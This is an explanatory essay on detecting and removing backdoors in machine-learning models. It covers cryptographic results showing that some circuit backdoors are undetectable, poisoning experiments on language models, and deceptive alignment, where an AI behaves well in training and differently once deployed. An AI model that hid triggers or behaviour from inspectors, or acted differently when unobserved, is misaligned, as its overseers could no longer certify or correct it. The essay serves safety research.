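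For example, suppose d is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion. Each prediction uses about 200 million examples, which include an affected input at most a fifth of the time. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

If ε is as large as 1/d, there may be d equally likely inputs whose outputs the attacker can set independently. The defender then can't tell from the other outputs that the attacker has changed one.

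### What an efficient defender can do

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method wins with any desired confidence whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial.

They proved that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable in this sense, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, if an efficient algorithm can find a function that is right on almost all inputs using only random labelled examples. The defender makes its predictions with such an algorithm and votes as before.

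Defence is also sometimes possible when learning isn't. In one example, each function has random outputs and may have one exception written into its description. Nobody can learn these functions from examples, but the defender can look up the exception and check whether the suspicious input matches it. This case is artificial because the functions need an exponentially large table of random values, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the table.

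Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branches on its value, and continues until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the steps the suspicious input takes to reach its leaf, and flag the input if the count is too high.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If x\* ended fewer than 30 steps down in both f and f\*, the two paths together would check fewer than 60 bits. Every input that matched x\* on those bits would get the same two conflicting answers, and there would be more such inputs than the attacker is allowed to change. So x\* must end at least 30 steps down in at least one of the trees. Only one input in 2³⁰ reaches a particular leaf 30 steps down, so with at most 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of ending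 that deep or deeper in f. Therefore x\* almost certainly ends at least 30 steps down in f\*.

The defence takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone. They call the defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computed its answer, without running the function on any other input.

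Mechanistic defences may be harder to find for other programs. A defence that looks for a gate receiving an unusual combination of inputs can fail on formulas built from AND and OR. Thomas Read found two such formulas whose outputs differ on only one input, although every gate in the altered formula receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the altered formula in an equivalent form exposes the difference, so a defence might have to simplify formulas before examining them.

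If iO and one-way functions exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits. Christiano and colleagues prove this using puncturing, the technique that lets Sahai and Waters publish an encryption program. The backdoored circuit differs from the original on one input out of 2ⁿ, and no polynomial-time defender can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the circuit and the trigger.

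The circuit still contains all the information a defender needs. A circuit that takes a million bits to describe belongs to a class with VC dimension at most a million, so with n = 128, a defender with unlimited time would lose fewer than one game in 10³¹. The backdoor is hidden only because finding it takes too much computation, like the key of a good cipher. It is an open question whether an efficient defence exists for circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n.

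### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their assumptions differ from those of Christiano and colleagues. The attacker supplies the model and may choose the trigger, but doesn't control the data, including the correct answers. The defender only queries the model and never looks at its weights.

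For each kind of data, their definition of success, which doesn't mention triggers, fixes in advance a distribution of clean models, such as those that honest training would produce. Whatever accurate model the attacker supplies, the cleaned version must be nearly the same as a random draw from that distribution, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result. Cleaning must also take fewer resources than training a new model, or there would be no point in using the suspect one.

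Goldwasser and colleagues can do this for three classes of function, one of which is the Fourier-heavy functions. If bits are written as +1 and −1, any function of n bits is a weighted sum of products of some of them. For instance, the majority vote of three bits is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. A function is Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least some threshold τ in absolute value.

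If the suspect model is accurate enough, its weights must be close to the true ones. The defender can therefore query it to find which products have large weights, and will get the same list whatever backdoor the model contains. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from fresh data.

This class includes decision trees of depth at most log n. For 1,024-bit inputs and depth 10, a known method for learning such trees from random examples takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while cleaning takes polynomial time. But the proof requires uniformly random inputs and a suspect model that is wrong on at most about one in 38 million of them. Just confirming that accuracy would take tens of millions of labelled examples.

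For linear functions, the defender cleans one answer at a time. For an input x\*, they pick two random points on a straight line with x\*, query the model there, and extend the line back to x\*. If the model gives 7 and 9 at distances 3 and 4 from x\*, the answer is 1. Each point on its own is uniformly random, and the attacker can't have corrupted most of the model's values without making it visibly inaccurate, so both values are usually correct. The defender repeats this and takes the median to remove the remaining bad values.

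The method needs no fresh data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables, n. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. But extending the line magnifies errors. If the model had given 7.1 instead of 7, the answer would have been 1.4. In general, the error is guaranteed to be at most 20n times the model's own, or 2,000 times with 100 variables. A second method uses fresh data and reduces this growth to roughly n^0.9 if the noise in the data is harmless.

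The third class is polynomials of degree d. The defender fits a curve to d + 1 points on the line, and errors now grow much faster. For 100 variables and degree 3, the proof's bound allows them to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁴.

No such method can work for all data. If the correct answers followed no pattern, the suspect model's answers on some inputs would give no information about the right answer on any other. Cleaning the model would then take about as many examples as training a new one. The defender therefore has to assume something about the data, and can't always test the assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and ask whether such methods can work for broader classes that are common in real data. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to a chatbot's prompts belong to such a class.

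### Does iO rule out assurance from interpretability?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network does from its weights and internal values. The theorem about circuits suggests an argument that they can never guarantee a network is safe. Networks can compute whatever circuits can, and if iO exists, some circuits contain a behaviour that no efficient inspector can find. So an inspector who finds nothing wrong with a network has learned nothing about whether it contains such a behaviour.

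The assumption that iO exists is reasonable, since Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed it from assumptions that most cryptographers accept. Nobody can yet run an obfuscator on a language model, but the theorem about lattice problems doesn't depend on iO, so an attacker might not have to wait for a practical obfuscator.

The argument establishes that no efficient method can certify every possible network, but an inspector only needs a method that works on the networks developers actually train.

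### Networks that come from ordinary training

In the theorem, an adversary designs the circuits to defeat the defender. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* accepts that ordinary training is unlikely to produce circuits that precise.

There is also evidence that training limits how well a rule can be hidden. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples makes the model follow a secret rule, training is an efficient way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a working copy. So these attackers can't give a model a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

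Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule was that the number at a secret position had to be at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. A harder rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. On that rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

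The defender in these experiments already had examples of the trigger, which the weights alone don't provide. In another test, the defender ran a tool on the attacker's model to search for likely triggers. This worked for simple trigger rules but failed in most runs on the most complex one, which required ten separate strings to appear in the text. The defender also had to tell the tool which response to look for, and a real inspector might not know that. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

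The Alignment Research Center's best reply to the objection about ordinary training is that a network can be obfuscated in an informal sense, meaning that it can be hard to understand even if nobody tried to hide anything. Most of what happens inside large trained networks remains unexplained. In Florencio and Barton's experiment, the main circuit was still visible after a simple form of scrambling, but they were looking for a circuit that other researchers had already described. An inspector looking for an unknown behaviour would have no such description to work from. This reply gives a reason to worry, but it no longer has a theorem behind it, so we need experiments to find out how hard trained networks are to understand.

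### When nobody hid anything on purpose

The Alignment Research Center studies backdoors mainly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to behave well when it appears to be in training and differently when there are signs that it isn't. In this case, training takes the attacker's place, and the trigger is any input that shows the system it is no longer being trained.

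A developer can keep the training data and a record of how the weights changed, which might make the inspector's task easier. In the theorem about circuits, the defender fails only because they don't have the attacker's key. With it, they could easily recognise the altered circuit, and training records might help an inspector in a similar way. The Alignment Research Center suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation.

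But the results that favour the defender also become less useful. Training would probably correct any misbehaviour that occurred often, so ε should be small enough for the voting defence to work. However, that defence relies on the trigger being random. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the system's own reasoning, and the replacement models might learn the same behaviour for the same reasons as the original.

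A mechanistic defence would avoid this problem if it could recognise the part of the network that distinguishes training from use. Few examples of mechanistic defences exist so far, and the one for decision trees doesn't apply to neural networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the Alignment Research Center's executive director calls its plan to find and use mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet".

Training records help less against a dishonest supplier, who can falsify them. The supplier could instead provide a cryptographic proof that it trained the model honestly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that such a proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since a dishonest supplier could choose them. The client could supply those numbers, or several independent servers could generate them jointly. But this works only if the client has specified the whole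 training procedure and is buying just computing time, not the supplier's expertise. Proofs of training are also currently far too slow for large models.

### Refusing to certify what looks obfuscated

An inspector could refuse to certify any network that appears to be obfuscated, even if they found nothing wrong with it. Obfuscation would be easy to notice today, because current obfuscation methods turn even a tiny circuit into gigabytes of data.

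The theorem about circuits doesn't rule out this policy. In its proof, both the original circuit and the altered one are obfuscated, and the defender can't tell which one they have. The theorem doesn't show that a defender would be unable to tell an obfuscated circuit from an ordinary trained network. Kalavasis and colleagues' result has the same limit, since it compares obfuscated networks with each other.

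The policy would also exclude honest owners who obfuscate their models to prevent theft. An owner who wanted both protection and a certificate could show the inspector the original network and prove that the obfuscated version came from it, but would then have to trust the inspector with the original weights.

The theorem about lattice problems is a stronger reply, because the backdoored models it describes are indistinguishable from honestly trained ones, so the inspector has no sign of obfuscation to notice. It applies to very simple models, in which training adjusts only the last step of the computation and the rest stays random. The same paper has a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Nobody has proved anything comparable for a transformer trained in the usual way, or shown that an inspector could always recognise a hand-built component in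 a large transformer. Kaneko notes that in 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into transformer weights.

An inspector could go further and certify only networks whose behaviour somebody can explain. A developer who hid a behaviour would then fail certification because the behaviour was unexplained, even if the inspector could not find it. At present every large language model would fail too, so the policy would in effect ban them until interpretability improves.

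### Whether removal is enough

The argument from iO also depends on the inspector having to find the hidden behaviour. iO would matter much less if the inspector could remove the behaviour without finding it. A cleaned linear model is safe even if its backdoor was cryptographically undetectable, because the cleaning method doesn't rely on detecting the backdoor.

For general circuits, iO also limits backdoor removal. A defender who could always work out the original function's output on a suspicious input could detect the trigger by comparing that output with the actual one. This is impossible if iO and one-way functions exist. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this obstacle by restricting the data and not trying to recover the original function's output. Their cleaned model may still be wrong on a particular input, but the attacker can't choose which one.

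Removal methods that take less computation offer weaker guarantees. The 2022 paper proved that some backdoors survive a little further training by the client. Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes an ordinary input. An attacker who knows how much the defender will alter the copies can prepare for it.

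Removing an unwanted behaviour also requires a standard for what counts as a clean model. If a dishonest supplier planted the behaviour, the standard can be the model that honest training would have produced. In deceptive alignment, honest training itself produced the behaviour, so a model that meets this standard could still have it.
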